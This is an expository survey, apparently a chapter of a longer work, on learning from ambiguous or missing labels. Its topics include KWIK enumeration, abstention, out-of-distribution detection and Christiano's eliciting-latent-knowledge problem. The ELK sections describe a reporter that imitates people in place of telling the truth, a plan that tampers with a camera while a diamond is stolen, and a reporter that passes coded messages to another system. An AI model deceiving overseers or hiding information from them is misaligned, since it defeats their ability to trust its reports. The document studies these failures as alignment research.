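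"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" found that standard reward models did not distinguish a preference everyone shared from a majority view with a large minority against it. Language models acting as judges also tended to pick a winner where people were divided. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A developer can take a wide range as a sign that people disagree about an answer, but the cause still matters, because a labelling error should be corrected, while an unclear request is a reason to ask the user a question.

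## How can a classifier recognise new inputs that its labels do not settle?

Even when labels are correct and unanimous, they may not settle how to classify a new input. In a well-known AI story, which probably never happened according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones in photographs. The pictures of Soviet tanks all came from sunny days and those of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich tells a similar, better-sourced story about his own laboratory. His colleagues made microscope slides of different kinds of bug on different days, and a classifier learned to identify the bugs from the size of the bubbles in the slides.

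The photographs in the tank story were easy to label, but two rules fit every label, one based on the type of tank and one on brightness. These rules give opposite answers for a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, which a person could classify at a glance, so another label would help. Conversely, suppose a classifier has learned from thousands of comments with two equally natural readings. No labeller can decide the next such comment, but every rule that fits the existing labels may predict the same even split for it, and another label would not help.

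*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses the tank story to introduce the problem of inductive ambiguity identification, a term from a 2014 research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The goal is to find methods that detect when the training data don't determine an input's class, and that consult a person only when necessary. Taylor gives a more everyday example in a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. If a training set contains only house cats and dogs, a classifier may have no way to infer that a wild cat is a cat.

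Ordinary training gives no warning when the labels do not settle a new input, because it produces one simple boundary and neural networks tend to be overconfident about it. Taylor and colleagues considered a method called conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as about 95% of the time. An ambiguous input would usually get several labels. However, the method assumes that new inputs come from much the same source as old ones. It also still allows some errors, and Taylor and colleagues were considering systems in which a single error could be disastrous.

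### Asking until the remaining rules agree

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a stricter standard, usually called KWIK. A program receives inputs one at a time, possibly in the order that makes the task hardest. For each input, it must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know". It receives the correct answer whenever it outputs "I don't know", but it may do so only a limited number of times.

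The simplest method that meets this standard is enumeration. The program starts with a list H of all the rules that might be correct. When an input arrives, it computes each remaining rule's prediction. If the predictions all agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise, it requests the correct label and deletes every rule that predicted wrongly.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts fights and another, when present, prevents them. The owner wants to predict whether a fight will break out but doesn't know who these two people are. With three patrons there are six possible rules:

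| Starts fights | Prevents them | Ann and Ben are in | Only Ann is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben | no fight | fight |
| Ann | Cal | fight | fight |
| Ben | Ann | no fight | no fight |
| Ben | Cal | fight | no fight |
| Cal | Ann | no fight | no fight |
| Cal | Ben | no fight | no fight |

On the first evening Ann and Ben come in. The rules disagree, so the program outputs "I don't know", and a fight breaks out. Only the two rules in which Cal prevents fights fit this result. The program can now predict no fight on any evening when Cal is there, although it still can't identify who starts the fights. If Ann later comes in alone and no fight breaks out, only one rule is left.

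The program requests a label only when at least two remaining rules classify the input differently, so each label eliminates at least one rule, but never the correct one. The program therefore makes no errors and requests at most |H| − 1 labels, where |H| is the number of rules at the start. With 20 patrons there are 380 rules, so it requests at most 379 labels, even though more than a million different groups could turn up. In the tank story, one labelled picture of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day would eliminate the brightness rule.

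The proof holds only if the correct rule is on the list. If it isn't, the remaining rules may all agree on a wrong answer, and the program will give that answer without asking. Taylor points out in the talk that the list for a real problem will almost certainly be incomplete, because the world is more complicated than any set of rules a program can hold. She suggests the weaker requirement that the program's initial probability for each possible rule be at least some fixed fraction of what it should be. Early results under this assumption were promising but incomplete.

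Labels also have to be free of errors, since one wrong reply can delete the correct rule. If replies vary at random, the program can instead estimate how often people give each label. To get one such frequency right to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it needs about

(1/2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

answers. For a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, that is 738 answers about a single kind of input. After that, the program may be confident that people divide evenly and stop asking. It has resolved the inductive ambiguity, but people still can't decide.

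### The price of never being wrong

Forbidding errors can force a program to ask a very large number of questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, consider a category with one member among 2ⁿ possible inputs. A program that answers "no" until it is corrected makes one mistake, when the member appears, and that mistake identifies the rule. A program that may never be wrong has to ask about each new input until it finds the member, which could take 2ⁿ − 1 questions.

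One compromise is to allow a few mistakes. Suppose there are a million rules and the program may be wrong once. If fewer than 1,000 of the remaining rules give the minority answer, the program gives the majority answer. Otherwise, it requests the correct label. Each request before the first mistake removes at least 1,000 rules, so there can be at most 1,000 such requests. After a mistake, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and enumeration needs fewer than 1,000 further requests. Adjusting the threshold along the way lowers the limit on total requests from about 2,000 to about 1,414, compared with 999,999 when no mistake is allowed. If two mistakes are allowed, the limit is 300.

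Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the mistake. Misfiling one holiday photograph to avoid almost a million questions is reasonable, but the method can't ensure that its one error will be harmless.

Even when the number of questions is tolerable, a program can't list every rule that a neural network might represent. Taylor and colleagues say that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of rules, such as short lists or linear rules with few variables. A version of these methods that allows for an incomplete list of rules may need exponentially many labels, even for linear rules.

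### When the person asked doesn't know either

All of these limits assume that every question gets an answer. Suppose Ann and Ben have spent the evening shoving each other, and the program has to ask the barman whether that was a fight. He says "I don't know", which is compatible with all six rules, so the program can't eliminate any of them. If the same thing happens the next night, the program will ask the same question and get the same reply. The limit of |H| − 1 no longer holds, because it depends on each question eliminating a rule.

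One approach is to infer the missing answers from other answers. Angluin and Slonim's *Randomly Fallible Teachers* studies a teacher who replies "I don't know" to each input with probability p, and who gives the same reply however often the program repeats the question. The program can also propose a complete rule. It then either learns that the rule is correct or receives an input that the rule gets wrong.

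These rules are lists of alternatives, each a combination of features that must all be present. Logicians call them monotone DNF formulas. For example, an alarm might sound if there is smoke and heat, or if someone presses the button. To learn such a rule, a program starts with a case in which the alarm sounds and removes one feature at a time until it finds a smallest combination that still sets off the alarm. An answer of "I don't know" can block this search. Angluin and Slonim's program then tries removing several features at once, up to some number d.

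This works because the possible cases overlap heavily. If the smallest combination is more than d removals away, at least 2^(d+1) − 2 of the cases within reach would also set off the alarm. The search stops too early only if the teacher can't answer about any of them. When p is one half and d is 3, there are at least 14 such cases, and the chance of stopping too early is below 1 in 8,000. For a rule with m alternatives and n features, the expected number of questions grows only in proportion to mn² when p is at most one half. Bshouty and Eiron (2002), in *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer*, extended the result to teachers who hardly ever answer.

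This recovery is impressive, but it doesn't cover most undecidable items. Angluin and Slonim open by asking whether "running" is a verb in "Tom is running back for his school football team". The answer depends on whether Tom is hurrying back or plays in the position of running back. Their model, however, assumes that each unanswered question has a right answer, which the program can reconstruct from other replies or learn when it proposes a wrong rule. Without more context, Tom's sentence has no right answer to reconstruct. The model also assumes that the gaps fall at random, whereas people tend to get stuck on particular kinds of input. Angluin and Slonim accept that a teacher who is less sure near the edge of a category might be more realistic, but they found random gaps much easier to analyse.

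Another approach is to make the gaps part of what the program learns. *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994) describes a program that has to learn both what the teacher knows and where that knowledge ends. Enumeration shows why this helps. Suppose a program is choosing among 100 possible cut-offs on a rudeness scale, above which a comment is toxic. It needs at most 99 questions if people always answer. If they can't decide about comments in the middle of the scale, each rule needs a lower and an upper cut-off, with "can't tell" between them. That makes 5,050 rules, counting those where the two cut-offs coincide. "I don't know" now removes every rule that predicted a yes or a no, so the number of questions is again limited, this time to 5,049.

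The program then learns a rule for when people can't decide, which is the purpose of a "can't tell" class. But the labeller has to be undecided about the same inputs every time. Frazier and colleagues found that monotone DNF formulas and box-shaped categories can still be learned despite these gaps, but that gaps make some other sets of logical rules much harder to learn.

### Finding a boundary from hesitation

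Yan and colleagues describe a search that uses labellers' abstentions to find the boundary of a category, since their labellers abstain most often near it. The program keeps an interval that is likely to contain the boundary and repeatedly asks labellers about the three points that divide the interval into quarters.

Their labeller abstains with probability 1 − √|x − 0.3|, which is 78% of the time at 0.25, 55% at 0.5 and 33% at 0.75. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Once it has enough replies to establish with confidence that abstentions are rarer at 0.75 than at 0.5, it can infer that the boundary is closer to 0.5 and discard everything above 0.75. It then repeats the procedure on the remaining interval. It also compares the yes and no answers at each point, and uses whichever difference becomes clear first. The procedure doesn't require the labeller's error or abstention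 rates in advance.

Using abstentions can greatly reduce the number of questions a program needs to ask. Suppose that labels also become less reliable near the boundary, and are no better than coin tosses at the boundary itself. If the program uses this labeller's abstentions, the number of questions needed to place the boundary within ε grows roughly as 1/√ε. An earlier method couldn't use the pattern of abstentions, and its guaranteed upper bound on the number of questions grows as 1/ε^2.5 when the reliability of the labels rises in proportion to the distance from the boundary. At ε = 0.01, these figures are 10 and 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

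None of this works if a labeller's hesitation is unrelated to how close an input is to the boundary. If a labeller abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the abstentions don't show where in that range the boundary lies, and the program has to rely on unreliable labels. The same would be true of a labeller who abstains because some photographs are blurred. A program can try to find out whether abstentions depend on the boundary, and *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* describes a method that chooses questions that provide information about both the category and the labeller's unknown abstention rate.

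People may also give wrong answers near a boundary instead of abstaining. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995) showed in *Learning with unreliable boundary queries* that a program can still learn certain categories with straight edges when this happens. Yan and colleagues' program would return a single number even for a vague category such as "many shops", which has no exact boundary. The number would fall somewhere in the region where people hesitate.

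### Conservative categories and a class for the unknown

Besides asking about ambiguous inputs, a system can guard against a rule that extends too far by drawing each category narrowly from the start. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then has to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might also accept a tiny screwdriver, which would be cheaper to produce. The narrowest rule would accept only the 10,000 originals, so the system could never make a new one. They want something in between, which they call a conservative concept, but they don't know exactly what counts as a reasonable one. One candidate is the set of objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers. In enumeration, these are the objects that every remaining rule accepts.

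Open-category classification has a similar aim. A classifier trained on cats and dogs should output "unknown" for a teapot, even though its training data included no teapots. The obvious solution is to add a third class of pictures of other things.

Some researchers object that "unknown" can't be taught as a class. Teapots, clouds and handwriting have nothing in common except that they are neither cats nor dogs, and "unknown" describes the classifier's information, not a kind of thing. They propose penalising a classifier during training for the share of all possible inputs that it assigns to a named class. Suppose an input is a single brightness value from 0 to 255 and all the dogs in the training data fall between 100 and 120. The rule "100 or more is a dog" covers 61% of the possible values, while "100 to 120 is a dog" covers 8%. Both rules fit the labels, but the narrower one gets a smaller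 penalty. For photographs, the number of possible inputs is too large to count, so the penalty would have to rely on an estimate.

Others reply that many training sets already have a "none of the above" class, and that it often works. If the examples in that class are varied enough, the simplest way to fit them may be to draw a boundary around the dogs. Defenders of the penalty answer that such examples limit the category only in the ways that somebody thought of. If no example is very shaggy, the classifier may treat anything shaggy as a dog. One could generate ever shaggier images and ask people whether each is still a dog, but a person or program still has to choose shagginess as the thing to vary. This method also offers little protection against inputs designed to fool the classifier.

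The objection is strongest for unfamiliar inputs, because whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the training set. Once a teapot is in the training set with the label "unknown", it is no longer unfamiliar, and the label doesn't guarantee that the classifier will recognise the next unfamiliar object. The objection doesn't apply to "can't tell" labels for blurred scans, because a scan is blurred whatever else the training set contains. It makes sense to keep the two outputs separate because they call for different responses. A familiar kind of scan that radiologists can't read may need a further test, while a scan from an unfamiliar machine may only need a radiologist to read it.

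### Do detectors notice unfamiliar situations?

Researchers have developed many detectors for unfamiliar inputs, mostly for image classification. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises recent experiments by his group at Berkeley on whether these detectors work for programs that act. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the program learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the program jumped over it and carried on to the right-hand wall. As with the tanks, two goals fitted everything in its training, in this case reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

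In a 2026 study by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut describes, the program could ask for help, and a mentor then played the rest of the level. Of the several ways of deciding when to ask that the study compared, two established types of detector did no better than asking at random. One of these types uses an ensemble, a group of models whose disagreement serves as a warning, much like the rules in enumeration. The two best methods were very simple. One asked when the probability of the program's most likely action fell below a threshold. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the chance that it had asked grew as the level went on.

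Plaut suspects that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those they usually have to detect. An ensemble may also miss the change if every model in it learned to run to the right, because the models will all agree. Enumeration fails in a similar way when the correct rule isn't on the list. Asking for help at a fixed rate works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm, so there is time to notice that the level is taking too long. If the wall had been deadly, help would often have come too late.

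The evidence on language models is more positive. In a 2025 study, Plaut and colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. In models fine-tuned for chat, these probabilities were badly calibrated, and more capable models were no better. But correct answers still tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models.

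A chat model's probabilities may therefore be useful for deciding when to abstain, if developers set the threshold by testing. Plaut describes a model whose probability is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.2 would make this model answer every question, while a threshold of 0.85 would make it abstain whenever it would be wrong. Every question in the study had one correct answer, so the results don't show what the probabilities would be when several answers are acceptable or none is justified.

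### Acting cautiously without an answer

Detection is useful only if the program then responds sensibly. In another 2025 study that Plaut summarises, Bonagiri and colleagues tested the simplest form of caution, stopping. They gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving software tools, and another language model scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. One version of the instructions only mentioned that the model could quit. A more specific version required it to quit if, for example, it couldn't rule out harmful consequences or needed more information to act safely.

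| Instructions | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| May quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Must quit in specified situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The specific instructions added only a few sentences, but they produced a substantial gain and hardly reduced helpfulness. However, the experiment didn't include instructions that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may have come from the reminder about safety. All the tasks also came from one benchmark, and Plaut wants to see the result repeated on others.

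Stopping is not always possible, and a program learns nothing if it always stops. Plaut and colleagues have proved that a program can do better by asking a mentor for help, even where some mistakes are permanent. It acts by itself in familiar situations and asks the mentor to show it what to do in unfamiliar ones. Over time, the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, and so does the average amount by which it falls short of the mentor. If the number of requests equalled the square root of the number of steps, the program would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million.

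The proof assumes that what the program learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the program can measure similarity perfectly, which no current detector can do. It also assumes that the mentor always has an action to show, so a mentor who replied "I don't know" would cause the same problem as the barman.

Liaw and Plaut (2026) removed the mentor and gave their program a safe fallback that earns nothing. At each step, the program follows what it learned in training if the situation is within a certain distance of familiar ones, and otherwise uses the fallback. Within that distance, it also switches to the fallback for any kind of situation where results show that the fallback is better. The distance is greater for a program that will run for more steps. In the long run, the program's average result approaches the best possible, provided that each situation arises independently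 of the last and that rewards change gradually, rather than dropping suddenly, as situations become less familiar. The program also needs to observe the result each time it acts, but many of the judgements that people can't make never produce a result to observe.

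## Beyond what people can label, does a model learn the truth or the human answer?

Some questions have a right answer that people can't find. Suppose a model predicts what will happen next in camera footage of a street. People can easily label "Did the van stop outside the bank?", but they can't label "Is the driver being blackmailed?" if the footage shows nothing odd. The model may still have to represent the blackmail in some form to predict where the driver goes tomorrow. If its developers train it to answer questions using only examples that people can label, how will it answer the question about blackmail?

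Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes two policies the model could learn. The intended policy translates what the model represents into words, so it reports the blackmail. The instrumental policy predicts what the labelling process would record, so it answers "no", as a labeller would after watching the footage. Both policies give the same answer to every question people labelled correctly, so we can't tell from those labels which one the model has learned.

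### Which policy is simpler?

Training tends to find simple solutions, so the outcome may depend on how many bits it takes to specify each policy. In Christiano's illustration, both policies share a model of the world that takes a trillion bits. If this model already covers human behaviour, the instrumental policy needs only another 1,000 bits to point to the part that predicts the recorded label. The intended policy needs another 10,000 because it has to specify how words relate to the things the model represents. If each extra bit halves a policy's prior probability, the instrumental policy starts out 2^9,000 times as likely.

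The figures are invented, and many machine-learning researchers expect the opposite. From years of conversations, Christiano has the impression that most optimists count on a capable enough model to report what it represents. "Answer truthfully" is a short description of correct labels only for someone who already understands the words, even though it looks shorter than "answer as these people would". A model that classifies plants by their chemistry may contain nothing that corresponds to "tree", so it would have to learn a translation. It could avoid most of that work by predicting what a photograph of the garden would show and what a person would conclude from it. This shortcut gives the right number of trees unless the photograph misleads the person, as it could if someone put up a painted backdrop.

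Predictable labelling errors favour the instrumental policy, even when the intended policy is simpler. Suppose people mislabel 1% of yes-or-no questions, and a good model of them could predict exactly which ones. The intended policy, which answers truthfully, can only allow for a 1% chance of error on every question, which adds about 0.08 bits of log loss per label. If the intended policy were 9,000 bits simpler, the instrumental policy would still overtake it after about 111,000 labels. Careless slips do less damage, because no model can predict them.

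### Making the truth easier to learn

Christiano's first remedy is to train a model with two outputs, one for the true answer and one for what a person would say. Learned separately, they would need 11,000 bits on top of the world model. His method first settles both outputs and half of the world model. It then fills in the other half, including the facts about how people answer questions, using only possibilities that make the two outputs agree on a set of correctly labelled questions. Very few imaginable ways of answering would fit the correct use of language, so this requirement narrows the choice enormously. If it leaves one possibility in 2^10,000, it saves 10,000 bits:

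| What the model learns | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| What a person would say | N + 1,000 |
| The true answer | N + 10,000 |
| Both, separately | N + 11,000 |
| Both, with agreement required on the labelled questions | N + 11,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000 |

At best, this brings the truth level with imitation. To put the truth ahead, Christiano proposes two ways of labelling, a quick answer from a person and a long investigation with more footage, more witnesses and help from AI systems. The developers include some questions where the investigation has shown the quick answer to be wrong, so a model that copies quick answers will fail on them. A model could copy the investigation instead, but Christiano hopes this would take more bits (2,000 in his example), because a model can't easily simulate an investigation that uses other AI systems as complex as itself. But the investigation will also produce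 some wrong labels, and nobody can correct those.

Christiano's remaining remedy would have people compare two answers, and would use the comparison only when they are confident that one answer is clearly better. If a room contains seven chairs, one of them hidden behind a curtain, a labeller who has to enter a number will enter six, which trains the model away from the truth. A labeller comparing "six" with "seven" could also question the model about its answer, hear about the curtain and realise that they might be wrong. If they then abstain, training at least does not penalise the true answer.

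Dropping undecided cases can bias a classifier, as with the 1,000 chest scans, but here it protects the model from confident mistakes. It also leaves the model untrained on the questions people find hardest. A labeller who doesn't suspect a hidden chair won't abstain. If the model doesn't represent the seventh chair either, the wrong label does little harm, since even a truthful policy would have answered six. Christiano expected few of the details in these proposals to survive.

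### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known version of the problem. An AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might tamper with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

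The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where a weaker system runs the vault and people can see everything. A reporter that follows the intended policy is a "direct translator", and one that follows the instrumental policy is a "human simulator".

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
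|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | no | no |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that shows the diamond | no | yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the first two rows, so both reporters have the same loss. The third row matters most, because the system searches for actions that people will approve of. With a human simulator, a plan that fools the camera passes the test as easily as one that protects the diamond. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a system that can make sophisticated plans might fool those too.

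They deliberately chose a question with a clear meaning. The predictor might store what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". A direct translator would only have to find the diamond's coordinates and pick the matching description. Labellers can't decide such a case because they lack information, not because the category is vague or a second answer is acceptable.

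Soon afterwards, the Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. It also described a way each main type of proposal could fail.

One proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. Two situations can produce the same video, and only a direct translator will distinguish them. But a human simulator can also vary its answers, by using the internal state to pick at random from the situations a person would consider possible.

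A cleverer idea is to imagine a thief who raises the screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the movement fits between two frames of the video. The direct translator answers "no" throughout. The human simulator jumps from "no" to "yes" when the screen becomes fast enough, so the developers could penalise jumps. However, the predictor might store its information as sentences. A direct translator would then jump as well, because adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning.

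Another proposal rewards a reporter if its answers help a second AI system, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. Truthful answers should help with this. But the reporter could also pass information to the second system in code, through its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Since these answers don't have to be true, the reporter could choose them to fit the code, and training would reward it for doing so.

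These are possible failures, and nobody has shown that real training would produce them. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can think of one plausible case where it fails, so a rejected strategy might still work most of the time.

### Could one new answer lead to all the others?

One response to the vault problem argues that a complete solution would be suspiciously powerful. It considers an automatic method for finding reporters that comes with two guarantees. A reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no". It also answers "yes" to at least one case that people couldn't label, as long as the predictor's calculations contain the necessary information. The argument then runs as follows:

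1. People label, without error, a set of cases that they can decide.
2. The method finds a reporter that answers "yes" to a case outside this set. Since a "yes" is always right, that case now has a reliable label.
3. The developers add the case to the labelled set. If the old predictor has nothing more to offer, they train a new one on different data.
4. They run the method again on the larger set and keep every reporter it finds. A case counts as a "yes" if any reporter says so, which is safe because none of them ever gives a false "yes".
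5. The process can't stop while there are "yes" cases left to find. When it does stop, every other case must be a "no", so all cases have been settled.

Suppose there are 1,000 "yes" cases and people can label 600 of them. If each round is guaranteed to add at least one new answer, the process takes at most 400 rounds, so it seems guaranteed to reach all of them.

People sometimes meet a case so unfamiliar that they have to adjust a concept to fit it, and how they adjust it depends on what they want the concept for. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event who sort pilots into licensed and unlicensed may have to place an experienced foreign pilot without a local licence. The right group depends on whether they care more about safety or about the law. A reporter that settles every case would have to make these choices the way people would want. Its training labels covered only plain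 facts, such as whether a diamond was in a vault, so it is unclear where it would get the information to do this.

The main example is a surgical plan that would turn someone's dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and a mirrored dog couldn't use any food on Earth. The owner asks only whether the dog will be healthy, and the people who provided the labels had never heard of this problem. Moving or turning the dog would be harmless, as would mirroring a diamond. The argument is that a reporter has to know what people value about dogs to see that mirroring one is different. Its developers could add a rule against mirroring, but another strange case would soon need another rule.

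Critics have replied that the process may stop early. For example, a reporter might accept only what follows logically from the existing labels. Each round could also add fewer cases than the last. If people can label 40% of all cases and later rounds add 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total never passes 60%. The argument's proponents admit they haven't shown that the process reaches the end, but respond that a reporter can't know where to stop unless it knows what people value. That seems too strong, since a reporter that accepts only logical consequences would stop long before mirrored dogs without any view about dogs. But such a reporter is no longer guaranteed always to find one more case, and it may say "yes" too rarely to be useful.

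The true labelling may also leave some cases undecided. Nobody has to decide whether a diamond is still the same diamond after a machine has taken it apart and rebuilt it. The reporter can answer "ambiguous", and the system can choose a plan under which the diamond is plainly safe. This works well for choosing plans, because a system needs only one good plan and can ignore the doubtful ones. But the reporter still has to recognise which cases are doubtful, and the mirrored dog looks like a clear "yes" to someone who knows nothing about left- and right-handed molecules.

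The most damaging reply is that the argument changes which cases it covers partway through. It starts with questions that have an objective answer in every case considered, which excludes ambiguous cases. Settling all the remaining cases might be difficult, but it would not require anyone's values. If ambiguous cases are included, there was never a good reason to believe in a method with both guarantees. This reply resolves most of the puzzle, but a practical difficulty remains because new inputs aren't marked as ambiguous or unambiguous.

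The dog is also a poor example of a concept that needs adjusting. An owner who learned that the dog would starve would reject the operation at once, whatever they thought "healthy" meant. The owner lacked information, and could have found the problem by asking a better question, such as whether the dog would be able to eat.

### Predicting what people would say after more thought

A model that copies people could copy what they would say after careful research. *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes a project with this aim by Ought, an organisation that worked on using machine learning to support deliberation. A single careful label may take five hours of work, so the project collected many quick judgements, which could serve as noisy labels, and fewer slow ones.

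*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true. Some statements required rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others were claims by American politicians, which the volunteers could research online. For the estimates, volunteers answered after 15 seconds, could revise their answer during the next minute, and then had three more minutes to make a final judgement. For the political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected 18,577 judgements on 2,379 estimation statements and 7,974 judgements on 1,769 political claims.

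They then tested how well various methods predicted the slow judgements. In the hardest version, the training data included slow judgements for only 3% of the pairs of person and question. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better:

| Prediction of the slow judgement | Estimates | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best method, with 3% of slow judgements | 0.112 | 0.127 |
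| Best method, with all slow judgements | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| The true answer, with complete certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| The average judgement of true or false statements | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The last two rows show that someone who knew every answer and expected everyone else to know it too would predict people's answers worse than someone who always said 50%. Knowing the truth helps only after adjusting for how hesitant people are. Predicting the human answer is therefore different from finding the truth, even when people have time to think, and training on slow judgements trains a model to predict the human answer.

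The project provides little evidence on whether machine learning can predict careful judgement. Evans and colleagues say their dataset is unlikely to be a good test of this. The slow answers were only somewhat more accurate than the quick ones, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. The dataset also had too few questions for the language models of the time to learn much from the wording, though current models would probably reduce this problem.

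None of the questions was beyond what people could answer, either. The researchers could calculate the answers to the estimation questions. For the political claims, the "true answer" was a professional fact-checker's verdict, which is itself a slow human judgement. A model that matched every verdict might have learned either the truth or how to predict fact-checkers.

### Easy questions and weak labels

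Experiments on easy-to-hard generalisation use a training plan like the one in the vault story. Developers train a model on easy questions with reliable labels and hope that it will also answer hard ones truthfully. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this succeeded with a probe, a simple formula that scores a statement using a language model's internal activity. The probe was trained on simple statements but also worked on harder multiple-choice questions.

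In their experiments, the easy data are statements about which of two numbers is larger, and one of the hard tasks is judging solutions to school maths problems. That is a large step for a probe, but any maths teacher could have labelled the solutions. Success would therefore show that a model can go beyond its training labels, but not that it can go beyond people, since imitating a competent labeller would also give the right answers.

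Related research uses unreliable labels on the hard questions themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named this approach weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023, and it aims to use weak supervision to bring out abilities that a strong model already has. A model can do better than its labeller if the labeller's mistakes are random and not too frequent, because the right label is still the most common one, as with the moderators who missed some clear threats. But if all the mistakes are on one recognisable kind of trick question, the model can learn to repeat them. A stronger model is better at recognising such patterns, so it could also imitate human error more closely.

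To measure whether a model is more accurate than its labellers, researchers need an answer key that they keep out of training. They can therefore test only questions that somebody could answer, or whose answers came from a record or a calculation. The best substitutes for questions that nobody can label are questions that the labellers get wrong but whose correct answers are known.

### Labels that the model gives itself

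Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, remove human labels altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained language model. It scores a set of labels by

score = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

Each probability is the model's probability for an item's label, given all the other items and their labels. A contradiction is a violation of a simple rule, such as that two answers can't each be better than the other.

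Suppose there are two pairs of statements. In the first pair, one statement is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair compares cheating on a software test with writing correct code in the same way. The rules require exactly one statement in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The set that marks honesty and correct code as more harmless gets the highest score, because each of those labels makes the other easier to predict.

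With thousands of items, a computer can't try every combination of labels. The program starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label the model considers most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score, and may also keep one that lowers it, with a probability that falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, it accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time at the start and about 2% after a thousand steps. A bad set of starting labels therefore does limited damage, and when Wen and colleagues started the search with only wrong labels, accuracy fell moderately.

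α usually starts at 50, which gives the contradictions very little weight. If one label's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score goes up by about 29 points, enough to outweigh more than a dozen contradictory pairs. This helps to explain why the program needs a separate repair step.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models, which Meta publishes, on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels:

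| Task | What counts as right | Trained on correct labels | Trained on people's labels | Trained on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions | a known solution | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | the benchmark's answer key | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | a majority of four people | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | what the bloggers stated | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

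The column for people's labels has only one entry because the detailed results don't give accuracy for training on those labels in the other tasks. How each task defines a right answer matters more for telling whether a model learned the truth or the human answer. For chatbot replies, the test labels are human opinions. The model trained on ICM labels agreed with the panel slightly more often than one trained on single labellers' choices, which suggests that ICM removed some of the noise in individual judgements. This result can't show that the model was better than human judgement, because human judgement was the standard.

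The misconceptions are a better test because the popular answer is wrong, so a model that repeated what most people believe would do badly. But experts know the true answers and have written about them, so a language model could have learned both the misconception and the correction from its training text. Meta doesn't publish that text, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it contained the benchmark.

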